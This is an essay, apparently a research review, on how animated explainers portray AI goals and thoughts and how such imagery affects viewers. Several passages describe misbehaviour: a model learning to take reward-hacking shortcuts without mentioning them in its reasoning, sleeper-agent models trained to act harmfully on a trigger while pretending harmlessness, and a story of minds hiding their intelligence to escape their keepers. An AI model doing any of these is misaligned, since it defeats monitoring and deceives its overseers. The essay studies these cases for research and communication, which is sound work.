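A panel of other language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An instruction stressing the importance of doing well raised the figure to 76.8%, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. Even when the outcome at stake was saving 1,000 lives, the work was no better than with no stated outcome.

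Outcomes did matter when winning would fund something plainly harmful. The models then wrote worse, and their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with nothing at stake. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid these causes, so the result looks more like a learned aversion than a general desire for higher utility.

Preferences matter more when the task is a choice or a recommendation. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute measured how five models ranked 72 entities, then asked the models for advice on which should receive a donation. The advice followed the rankings closely, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved entities they liked less. But when correct answers to a reading test would earn money for one of the entities,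 two models did slightly better for those they preferred, one tended to do worse and two showed no clear difference. The researchers found no effect on more complex tasks.

In another experiment, reported in *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The models tended to pick shorter versions of dull jobs such as alphabetical sorting, and avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. They most preferred questions that invited the sort of text they wrote when free to write anything. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically large enough that models would choose the most popular kind 97% of the time. More capable models again had stronger and more consistent preferences.

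These results are compatible. A person can have firm, predictable taste in films and still not type any faster to earn a cinema ticket. Language models appear to have real tendencies to choose some things over others, but a goal meter also implies that the machine puts all its effort into raising the number, which the models didn't do on these writing tasks.

### The nearest thing to a dial

If a language model had a meter, researchers should be able to find it in the network. Mazeika and colleagues predicted utilities from models' internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes a more detailed search in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The study used the model's choices between pairs of tasks to fit a utility to each of 10,000 tasks, then trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates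 those utilities from the model's internal activity.

The probe's estimates correlated at 0.86 with the utilities of new tasks. The probe could have been tracking only each task's subject, since mathematics has high utility for the model and harmful requests have low utility. But when the prompt told the model that it hated cheese, the model chose cheese tasks less often and the probe's readings for them also fell, roughly as a meter's should. The probe had not been trained on such instructions.

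However, the probe's accuracy depended on which persona the model was playing. It still worked fairly well for a practical Midwesterner and a devotee of beauty, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.73. The correlation fell to 0.38 for a villain and −0.16 for a sadist, which made the probe useless for the sadist. Some of the preferences seem to belong to the persona, so a single meter for the whole network could be wrong when the persona changes.

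Adding the probe's pattern to the model's activity for one task and subtracting it for the other had a modest effect. It changed the model's choices by about 17%, and only among pairs where the model was already undecided. A random pattern had no effect, so the change was due to the probe's pattern. But most of what determines the model's choices must lie outside that pattern.

### Where a meter is accurate

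A meter is a nearly accurate way to depict a chess engine's goal. The engine gives each position a number, often in units of a pawn, and compares those numbers to choose a move, so changing them would change its play. An animation of the evaluation rising shows a quantity that the engine computes and uses, although the number is an estimate of who is winning and can be wrong.

A game score accurately records how many points the player has and, if those points were the training reward, shows what training strengthened. But it doesn't show that an agent trained on the score is trying to raise it. The agent may have learned to run right because the points were usually there, in which case it would keep running right if somebody moved them.

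Most of what a goal meter shows about a language model is made up. The meter presents one fixed, explicit goal, whereas the model has many tendencies, which a prompt or persona can change and which researchers have to infer from thousands of choices. The meter also makes the problem look easy to fix, because viewers who see a dial marked "paperclips" may reasonably wonder why nobody turns it to "human happiness".

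The simplest correction is to show the score with the trainer instead of the model. In a scene about training, it could be on the trainer's clipboard, next to a note of what the trainer actually wanted, and the clipboard could stay in the training room when the model leaves.

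## How do videos show what an AI is thinking?

Animators mostly show an AI's thoughts as words, as a glowing brain or network, or through a story in which another character stands in for the machine. All three methods have some basis in how real systems work, but they imply more about an AI's thinking than the research supports.

### Thoughts in words

By convention, a cartoon thought bubble shows what a character really thinks, and the other characters can't read it. A voice-over or on-screen text works the same way when it presents an AI's thoughts.

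Animators used to make up an AI's thoughts, but many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If you ask how many days there are in 17 weeks, a model may first write that a week has seven days and that 17 × 7 is 119. The program running the model feeds each new word back into it, so the model can build on what it has written, much as a person uses scratch paper. Researchers call this written reasoning the *chain of thought*.

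An animator who shows an AI's thinking as sentences on the screen can base them on the reasoning a model writes out. But that text leaves out the enormous amount of arithmetic the model does to produce each word, and the reason the model writes for an answer may not be what determined the answer.

Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any product. Training penalised the model for reward hacking, meaning shortcuts to a high score, and the penalty was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. According to the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, hacking-related words became 61% rarer during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

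These percentages measure different things, so a common scale makes them easier to compare. If we treat the 26% rise as a rise in shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts early on would take 126 later.

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Mentioned | 89 | 80 |

By this rough estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall must therefore partly reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts, perhaps more briefly or in milder words. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, when it had increased.

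In a comparable run where the penalty did not cover the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning it. Dragan and Popa (2026) use the episode in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Even at the end, nearly two thirds of the model's shortcuts were mentioned in its written reasoning, so such reasoning is still worth reading, but it may be getting less informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning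 than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

Scriptwriters usually add a motive to these thoughts. The line "I must hide this from them" implies that the machine has a self, a plan and an attitude toward its makers, though the model in Google's run may only have learned that certain phrases lowered its score.

### Turning numbers into sentences

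A tool that Anthropic released in May 2026 seems to provide a real thought bubble. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it as "turning Claude's thoughts into text". Its input is the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the model computes while processing words.

The tool uses two more copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the original numbers. Training rewards descriptions that lead to a close match, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score like this:

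score = 1 − (average squared error of the recreated activations ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect match scores 1, and a tool that always guessed the mean would score 0. Anthropic's tools reached 0.6 to 0.8. The formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. The descriptions are in fluent English because the researchers first trained the tool on summaries Claude had written, then penalised it for drifting too far from that style.

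Some of the descriptions pick up something that affects the model's behaviour. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the tool's description already mentioned a rabbit before the second line began. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, along with related words, converted both versions back into numbers, and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time this changed the rhyme, most often to "mouse" or "house". The same description quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text.

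The tool's descriptions also suggest that Claude sometimes suspects it is being tested without saying so. They suggested this 16% of the time in a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 26% of the time on a standard set of coding problems, and less than 1% of the time in real conversations. In another experiment, automated investigators had to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it.

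Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without being right about it, just as "the doctor's house" can get a visitor to the right door years after the doctor has moved out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that fewer descriptions mentioned testing when the tests were made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld point out that this would also happen if the activation encoded only that a prompt looked artificial, and not a belief about being tested.

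The objection is a good one, and it also applies to the rabbit example. Changing the description changed the rhyme, so the activation matters, but the experiment doesn't show that "plan" is the right word for it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) gives another reason for caution, because its small, separate model described the activations of larger models better than describers built from those larger models did. The sentences come from a trained interpreter model, so an animator who has the AI speak them in its own voice presents the interpreter's guess as the AI's own account.

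### Glowing brains, dots and lines

The standard picture of a neural network is a few columns of dots joined by lines. Each dot, or node, is a *neuron*, which holds one number at a time. Each line is a *weight*, a number set in training that controls how strongly one neuron affects another. If two neurons hold 2 and 3, and their lines to a third have weights of 0.5 and 1, the third receives:

2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 4

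In a drawing of a neural network, each dot stands for a unit that adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple adjustment, such as turning negative totals into zero, and passes on the result. A dot that lights up should mean that its number is large. The lines between dots stand for the weights, which normally stay fixed while a chatbot answers, so new lines appearing during a conversation would show a kind of learning that isn't happening. The picture also leaves out *attention*, the step that brings in information from earlier words.

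A glowing brain shows even less detail, although AI companies encourage the comparison between AI and brains. In its announcement, Anthropic likens activations to neural activity in the human brain and says they "encode Claude's thoughts".

For years, researchers warned that individual neurons rarely had just one meaning. A famous example was a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

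Cammarata helped establish that view, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he says he now thinks it was mostly wrong. From preliminary checks on an open model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately. Another 7% have two related jobs. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He argues that many neurons that seem muddled have extended their original job to related inputs. One began by detecting the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and ended up also responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

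Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find that researchers can describe neurons briefly and predict when they will be active, but Cammarata co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), from a different group, agree in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed, and also report that a model's facts are spread over many neurons.

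That last finding is the main problem with showing a concept as one lit dot. A neuron may respond mostly to the Titanic without containing everything the model has learned about the ship. Labelling a single dot "Titanic" would be a tolerable simplification, but labelling it "plan to deceive the user" would suggest that researchers can find a whole intention in one place, and perhaps that they could remove it by switching off that neuron.

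### The AI as a sleeping spy

Rational Animations' *AI Sleeper Agents*, written mainly by John Burden, is about an intention that nobody can see from the outside. It explains Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers trained language models to behave normally until a particular cue appeared, and then to do something harmful. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour.

The narrator begins with AI systems that run nuclear power plants safely for years and then all fail at once. He compares them to spies who live as ordinary citizens until a signal "wakes" them. The comparison is a memorable way to explain why good behaviour in testing may prove little. But a spy has a loyalty and a plan all along, much like the single creature some people see behind the shoggoth's mask. The models in the experiment had learned from examples to respond differently when the cue was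 present, and they didn't need a plan in the meantime to do that.

Some of the models had a private scratchpad, where they wrote that they had to pretend to be harmless because they were still in training. This reads like an overheard confession. The narrator mentions that the models' training had shown them how to write such things, but viewers may remember the confession better.

The second half of the video covers *interpretability*, the attempt to understand a model by reading its internal activity. Anthropic's researchers gave a model two invented conversations, one in which it answered a simple question truthfully and one in which it lied. They recorded the model's activations as a list of numbers for each conversation, then found the direction from the honest list to the dishonest one. They could then use how far a new prompt's activations lay along that direction to predict whether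 the prompt would trigger the harmful behaviour.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the method also works with two. If the honest conversation gives (1, 2) and the dishonest one gives (3, 1), the direction is the difference, (2, −1). Multiplying each pair of numbers by this direction and adding up the results gives a position on the line:

- honest conversation: 1 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 0
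- dishonest conversation: 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5
- new prompt with activations (4, 1): 4 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 7

The new prompt is beyond the dishonest example, so the detector would flag it. The question used in the invented conversations hardly mattered, and even asking whether the sky is blue produced an accurate detector. A needle on a dial would be a fair picture of this result, because the researchers reduce the activations to a position on a line. The signal is a pattern across the whole list of activations, so a glowing dot would misrepresent it.

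The narrator explains that nobody is sure why the method works, that it may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour, and that it could fail on a model that became deceptive by itself. More recent work suggests that behaviour researchers didn't plant can also leave such traces. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and can be detected as it happens. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

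These networks remain difficult to explain fully. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on taking models apart and working out how all the pieces interact. In the December 2026 statement of priorities, Lindsey says the team is shifting towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. The team finds that translating activations into text is useful for monitoring, but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier. A scene in which a scientist zooms into a glowing network and reads off a complete thought therefore shows something well beyond what researchers can currently do.

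### A planet of pebble-sorters

Stories can explain how an AI might reason without showing a machine. Rational Animations' Outcome Pump pursued a goal without having a mind, but the studio's "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps" shows a planet of thinking beings. Its narration is a story by Yudkowsky, read word for word.

The pebble-sorters believe that the most important thing in life is to build correct heaps of pebbles and scatter incorrect ones, though they can't explain what makes a heap correct. An ancient leader declared that 91 pebbles made a correct heap, and it took centuries for educated pebble-sorters to disagree. Much later, two countries fought a war over heaps of 1,957 pebbles. It ended when a philosopher displayed a heap of 103 pebbles next to a heap of 19.

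The narrator leaves viewers to work out why this was so persuasive:

91 = 7 × 13

1,957 = 19 × 103

To the pebble-sorters, a correct heap has a prime number of pebbles, so it can't be divided into equal smaller heaps of more than one pebble. When they discuss building an AI, some worry that it might make incorrect heaps, while others are confident that any machine so intelligent would make correct ones. Viewers, who presumably don't share the pebble-sorters' values, can see that the second group is mistaken. The machine could work out exactly which heaps its makers approve of and still have no goal of building them. Philosophers call this idea the *orthogonality thesis*, which says roughly that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

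The thesis needs only one clever machine with an odd goal, but the story adds leaders, philosophers, wars and regret over beautiful heaps that turned out to be wrong. These details make the pebble-sorters' certainty resemble our own certainty about morality. They also make the aliens resemble both an AI, because they are intelligent and devoted to something the viewer finds pointless, and us, because in their own debate they hope that a machine will share their values.

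The argument doesn't require two AI systems to want the same thing, but someone who notices only the aliens' resemblance to an AI could come away thinking of AIs as a people with a common cause. The aliens' values also reduce to a rule that a pocket calculator can check for small heaps, whereas nobody has found such a rule for human values.

### Humans in the machine's place

Rational Animations' *That Alien Message* (2024) adapts another Yudkowsky story, from 2008, and puts humans in the position of the AI. Arthur Frost's script imagines a world where one person in a thousand is an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one every 1.005 seconds. Notes for the animators call for two people on a hill to look at each other in confusion, and later for someone to line up the code in different ways until a pattern appears.

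The flickers turn out to be a picture, sent one *bit* (a single yes-or-no signal) at a time:

256 rows × 512 columns × 32 bits = 4,194,304 bits

Another picture arrives every ten years. After four pictures, the humans have worked out the physics of the senders' five-dimensional universe well enough to predict most of the fifth. They had about 16 million bits of data. The narrator explains that each bit can at most halve your uncertainty, so 20 perfectly used bits could pick out one possibility from about a million.

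The senders are tentacled aliens of modest intelligence who run the human world as a simulation and are trying to teach it the word "rock". The tentacles belong to the machine's keepers here, rather than to the machine as in the shoggoth meme. The humans fear that the aliens will switch them off, so they hide their intelligence and gain access to the aliens' internet. They then send messages that trick the aliens into making proteins, which assemble into tiny machines that the humans control. The humans spend a million years on these preparations, during which barely three hours pass for the aliens.

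The story is an argument that a system thinking much faster and better than its keepers could learn a great deal from very little information, and could escape by getting them to do things for it. Fitting a million years of thinking into three hours means thinking roughly three billion times as fast as the aliens, and no chatbot is close to that much faster than a person.

When Writer (2024) posted *That Alien Message* on a forum, a commenter called titotal described it as "a really bad analogy for AI risk". The humans in the story have a whole universe of computing power and can run physical experiments, while a real AI has only what people give it. Humanity as a whole would have more resources than the AI until it had seized a good deal of power. This is a serious objection to the escape, the part meant to worry viewers. But the story understates the danger in another respect, because the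 humans have to deduce everything about the aliens from scratch, whereas a language model starts with an enormous amount of human writing about how people think and what persuades them.

The stand-ins also add a united humanity, a fear of death and a conspiracy that lasts a million years. The argument requires only that a system have some reason to avoid being switched off, and even the task of fetching coffee would give it one. One reader of the script asked what freezing most of the population had to do with the metaphor. Another replied that Yudkowsky admits in the original that some details are there only to make the world coherent.

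The narration also openly encourages viewers to take the AI's side. For the first half, the narrator mostly calls the smart humans "they". Then the narrator proposes "Let's put ourselves in their shoes" and calls the humans "we" from that point on, including when they win and the aliens lose. One commenter was "terrified" by the video as an illustration of AI risk, while another began to describe what they would do "If I were an ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Two comments are little evidence about audiences in general, but they show that viewers can respond to the story from either side.

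### One event in three styles

Google's training run would look different in each style. With thought bubbles, the model's remarks about cheating would become rarer, and viewers would probably conclude that it was reforming, because they expect a bubble to contain whatever a character is thinking. A glowing network would keep flickering after the remarks stopped, so viewers would see that the machine was still doing something but couldn't tell whether it was cheating. A stand-in might be a schoolboy who copies his homework, gets scolded whenever he mentions it and learns to keep quiet. Viewers would understand that version at once, and many would sympathize with the boy.

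## Do these pictures change how much intent, danger and plausibility viewers see?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly varies how an AI looks in an explainer about misaligned AI, so the evidence on what these pictures do to viewers is indirect. The main experiments, from the closest to the most distant, used:

1. Animated videos: Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, drew a language model as a robot or as a box.
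2. Still pictures: Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people voice assistants, robots or killer AIs from films.
3. A picture beside a chatbot: Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication With and About*, compared a human avatar with a chip icon.
4. Text alone: Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, changed the wording of articles, and Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, changed the description of an imaginary assistant.

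The animated videos are the closest in form to explainers, but their makers didn't ask viewers about danger. Both text studies included questions about danger, so they are more useful on that point, even though their participants saw no pictures.

### A robot or a box

In November 2024 Chen and colleagues recruited 470 American adults who knew little about AI. They randomly assigned each person to watch either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. One video explained how a language model predicts the next word, another gave tips on using it as a tool, and the third presented it as a companion. The first two videos showed the model as a box labelled "LLM", for large language model, and the companion video showed it as a robot with the same label. Everyone then rated language models on 40 mental capacities, from 1 (not at all capable) to 7 (highly capable).

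| Capacities | Average after the companion video | Average in the other groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, such as reasoning and remembering | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional, which included having intentions | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| All 40 | 2.76 | 2.40 |

The researchers put intentions in the emotional group because people's ratings of them rose and fell with their ratings of capacities such as free will and self-awareness. Viewers of the companion video rated that group about half a point higher, though still near the bottom of the scale. Evidently, a few minutes of animation can make a language model seem to have more of a mind. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, and it appeared again in August 2025 with 604 new participants.

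It is much harder to say whether the robot contributed, because the scripts differed too. The companion video's narrator compares talking to a language model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you", and ends by calling the models "social and intelligent beings". Someone who listened without looking at the screen might have given the same ratings. The machine and tool videos had different scripts but showed the same box, and neither changed how much of a mind people saw. That result is equally consistent with the robot having an effect and with only the talk of friendship having one.

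Companion viewers saw more of a mind in the model than tool viewers did, but trusted its output less (4.31 versus 4.77 on a seven-point scale). Reani and colleagues, by contrast, found that people who saw a financial chatbot as more human tended to trust it more.

The videos also changed beliefs more than behaviour. In the August 2025 study, people answered eight difficult factual questions after reading answers from an invented model called Theta. Every group, including people who watched no video, agreed with Theta 74% to 77% of the time. Viewers of the machine video were less likely than others to accept a self-contradictory answer, which is the only sign that a video made anyone more careful.

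### Independence and feelings

An AI can seem to have a mind because it acts by itself or because it has feelings, but one of these traits might make it seem more dangerous than the other. Pauketat and colleagues tested this with written descriptions of Corion, an imaginary "smart artificial assistant". The autonomous Corion could turn itself on at any time, and one day it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. The sentient Corion felt intense pleasure when a breeze cooled the room. Other participants read that Corion lacked these abilities. Everyone then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

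In four main experiments, 2,702 Americans rated statements about AI in general, such as the claim that it may harm future generations. The table shows how much each trait raised perceived harm, in standard deviations. The values 0.24 and 0.11 were converted from the published test statistics.

| What people read about Corion | Effect of autonomy | Effect of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, present or absent (254 people for autonomy, 256 for sentience) | 0.28 | 0.32 |
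| Both traits, each present or absent, with the terms named (741) | about 0.24 | none detected |
| Both traits, each present or absent, without the terms (1,451) | about 0.11 | none detected |

These effects are small. With a difference of 0.28, if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about the autonomous Corion would be more worried in about 58% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

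Pauketat and colleagues conclude that autonomy is more threatening than sentience, a conclusion that depends on the two larger experiments. When people read about only one trait, sentience worried them at least as much as autonomy, probably because they inferred the other trait from it. People who read that the AI, Corion, had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it had none. When the description also specified whether Corion could act independently, its feelings made no detectable difference to perceived harm.

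Gray and Wegner got the opposite result in 2012. Readers found a supercomputer unsettling when it was described as able to feel, but hardly so when it was described as able to plan. However, the study measured unease, not perceived harm, so the Corion experiments are the better guide for an explainer about AI risk. In those experiments, independence alone raised concern a little, which is encouraging for animators who want to leave feelings out.

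Corion turning itself on is the written equivalent of a shape that starts moving without a push. An animator who makes a blob move this way may make AI seem more dangerous, even without drawing a face, although nobody in these experiments saw anything move. The experiments also tested fear with an oddly sympathetic character, an overworked assistant who gets blamed for a mistake, and a more sinister story might have produced larger effects.

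The added worry had no consistent effect on what people wanted governments to do. Describing Corion as autonomous never changed support for bans on advanced AI. Describing it as sentient raised support in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no difference in the largest experiment.

### Human-like words and alarming ones

People who object to human-like descriptions of AI usually assume that they change what readers believe. Hou and colleagues tested this between January and May 2026 with 815 people in the United States. Most read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about language models or recommendation systems, which pick what to show people on sites such as YouTube. Participants answered survey questions before and after.

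The researchers had edited the articles into two versions. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other stated that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Neither version argued that AI is good or bad. A separate group of 97 people read a "Doomsday" packet on catastrophic risks, which included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

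Hou and colleagues used *Bayes factors*, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of 13 measures, including concern about losing control of AI, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference. The result was inconclusive for the remaining measure, whether AI will match human teachers.

Readers of the Doomsday packet became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor of about 37). The evidence on whether the packet made them more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

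The fall in confidence about testing may be partly an artefact of the questions. The researchers asked different ones before and after the reading, in the same order for everyone, so the second set may simply have prompted gloomier answers. The result about society is more convincing because they asked the same question both times. But they didn't test a calm version of the Doomsday arguments, so it is unclear whether people responded to the arguments or to the alarming tone.

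The Doomsday readers also used more human-like language afterwards to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of only 2.7, which most statisticians would call weak. If the effect is real, a script about danger can encourage viewers to think of an AI as a person even when the animation shows nothing human.

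### Can a machine-like manner soften a warning?

In the first experiment by Silva Luna and colleagues, 862 people in Germany read a short news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Half the articles emphasised progress and half emphasised risk. Some versions presented the chatbot as human-like (warm and empathetic), some as machine-like (precise and objective), and some as neither.

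Among people who read about risk, machine-like wording raised trust in the AI by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the plain description. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28 points, but that result didn't survive a correction for testing several outcomes. The researchers also estimated how much each effect changed when the article was about progress instead. Adding that change gives the effect of the wording in the hopeful article:

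machine-like: 0.48 − 0.48 = 0

human-like: 0.28 − 0.40 = −0.12

The wording mattered mainly when the article was worrying, perhaps because those readers were looking for reassurance. An AI that seems cool and exact might therefore make a warning less effective, although animators who replace a cute robot with a sober machine usually expect the change to make the warning more effective.

In the second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. The bot was either "Kai", with a human avatar and a warm style, or "InfoBot", with a chip icon and a terse style. People felt a stronger personal connection with Kai, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, but trust in the two bots didn't differ reliably. The worrying article made people more afraid, and that fear lowered trust by about 0.05 points,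 a tiny amount. The article's overall effect on trust was indistinguishable from zero.

Kai and InfoBot differed in name, picture and style, so the avatar's own effect is unknown. Participants were also judging a chatbot as a source of scientific information. Someone who trusts a chatbot's account of brain implants may still think advanced AI could be catastrophic.

The results also call for caution because many participants may not have read the questions closely. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they relaxed the rule before analysing the results.

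### Skynet and the smart speaker

Bingaman and colleagues did vary the pictures separately from the text. In March 2020 they gave 1,936 American adults a definition of AI. Some people also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both and some read neither. The researchers independently assigned them to see no picture or one of three sets:

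- an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two personal robots that looked somewhat human, though not enough to be uncanny
- a robot and the Skynet logo from the *Terminator* films, with Ultron, the villain of an *Avengers* film

The pictures alone had no reliable effect on support for AI. The combination of text and picture did affect support, but it explained only about 1% of the variation in people's answers. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the speaker and Siri with the hopeful sentence, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the film villains with the warning. These two groups saw different sentences as well as different pictures, so the half-point gap can't be attributed to the pictures alone.

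This is the best evidence that a frightening picture doesn't frighten people much unless the words match it. But the pictures were stills of familiar characters, people saw them only once, and the study took place more than two years before ChatGPT came out. "Support" covered developing AI, funding research and opposing a ban, but a person who thinks AI is dangerous might well want more public money for research on it.

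Pictures have had stronger effects in research on other topics. In *A Clearer Picture*, Powell, Boomgaarden and colleagues tested images and text from news about war and conflict. Images alone changed opinions and intended behaviour more than text alone did. But viewers usually assume that a war photograph shows something that happened. They know that somebody made up the tentacles on a cartoon AI, so they have less reason to treat the picture as evidence.

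### Frightening, but is it plausible?

A viewer can find a cartoon machine frightening but be sure that nothing like it will ever exist. Surveys published in 2023 by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, came closer to measuring plausibility. They included 500 adults in the United States and the Netherlands, in ten groups of 50. Each group answered questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the risk of extinction from AI.

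People's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos appear to have raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since people had much less experience of AI in 2023.

There was no untreated group. Participants could easily guess what the surveys were about, and some may have raised their estimates because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Comparing videos with articles doesn't isolate the effect of the medium, because the videos and articles contained different arguments from different speakers. Participants generally considered mainstream media more trustworthy than YouTube channels, so the same video might persuade fewer people if they saw it on YouTube.

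The surveys also measured the share of people who named AI among the likely causes of extinction for the first time or ranked it higher than before. This ranged from 26% to 64% across the ten groups. The researchers counted a lower ranking as no effect, so even if people had merely been inconsistent, some would have moved AI up and counted as successes, with nothing subtracted for those who moved it down. The average estimate of extinction doesn't have this problem, because rises and falls can cancel out.

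People's answers about plausibility also depend heavily on how researchers ask. When the Observatory asked people to list the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, over 90% mentioned neither AI nor robots. Yet Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Many people apparently accept the idea when someone suggests it but don't think of it unprompted. An explainer could make viewers think of AI more often without making them believe the argument more firmly.

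### Does it look like science fiction?

A common objection to red eyes and killer robots is that they make a real risk easy to dismiss. This is reasonable, because viewers know these machines from fictional films and may also disbelieve an explainer that looks similar. But familiar images could also make the risk seem more plausible, because people often judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily. A film fan, for example, may easily imagine a machine that resists being switched off.

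There is little evidence to decide between these possibilities. FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (2021) identifies five common ways of thinking that make AI hard for the public to understand. It attributes them partly to science fiction about "robots taking over" and partly to deeper assumptions about intelligence, humanity and technology, which would remain even without robot films. People can also misunderstand the risk without ignoring it, as someone who expects the Terminator does.

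In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues tracked how attitudes toward AI changed in a representative panel of Americans. Watching science fiction was related to changes in support for AI only under certain conditions. People choose what they watch, and whatever draws them to science fiction may also affect their views of AI.

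Neither study compared a film-like AI with a plainer one in the same explainer. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, support for AI was lowest among people who saw the Terminator and Ultron pictures and also read the warning. If those pictures had made the danger seem absurd, support should have been higher in that group. This counts slightly against the objection, but nobody asked participants whether the danger seemed realistic.

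### Views, complaints and emails

Audience figures have an advantage over paid surveys because they come from people who chose to watch. On average, viewers watched only about a third of each of AI in Context's first two videos. People who leave at that point will have seen how the AI looks but may miss the explanation of why it acts as it does, so character design in the first few minutes may matter more than a careful correction near the end.

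Viewing time is a poor guide to plausibility. People watched a slightly larger share of the second video, but it was about an embarrassing episode that had really happened, while the first was about a scenario for the future. Complaints of speculation and alarmism, which AI in Context has had to consider, are a better sign that plausibility is a problem. The channel mainly films a presenter, so avoiding cartoon monsters is evidently not enough to prevent such complaints. However, people who comment are a small and unusual part of an audience, and their comments don't show how many others quietly found the video sensible.

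Emails to elected representatives are stronger evidence that people took a video seriously, because writing one takes effort. But comparing the emails sent after videos by Siliconversations and Rational Animations wouldn't isolate the effect of their drawing styles, because the channels have different audiences and make different requests. A video that asks for an email early on and links to a finished letter should produce more emails than one that mentions the idea in its last minute. Suppose 1,000 viewers of each video are willing to write, and 60% of them see a prominent request while 15% see a brief one. The first video would lead to 600 emails and the second to 150, even if both used identical drawings. Subscribers who already worry about AI would also be more likely to write, whatever the video looked like.

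### From words to pictures

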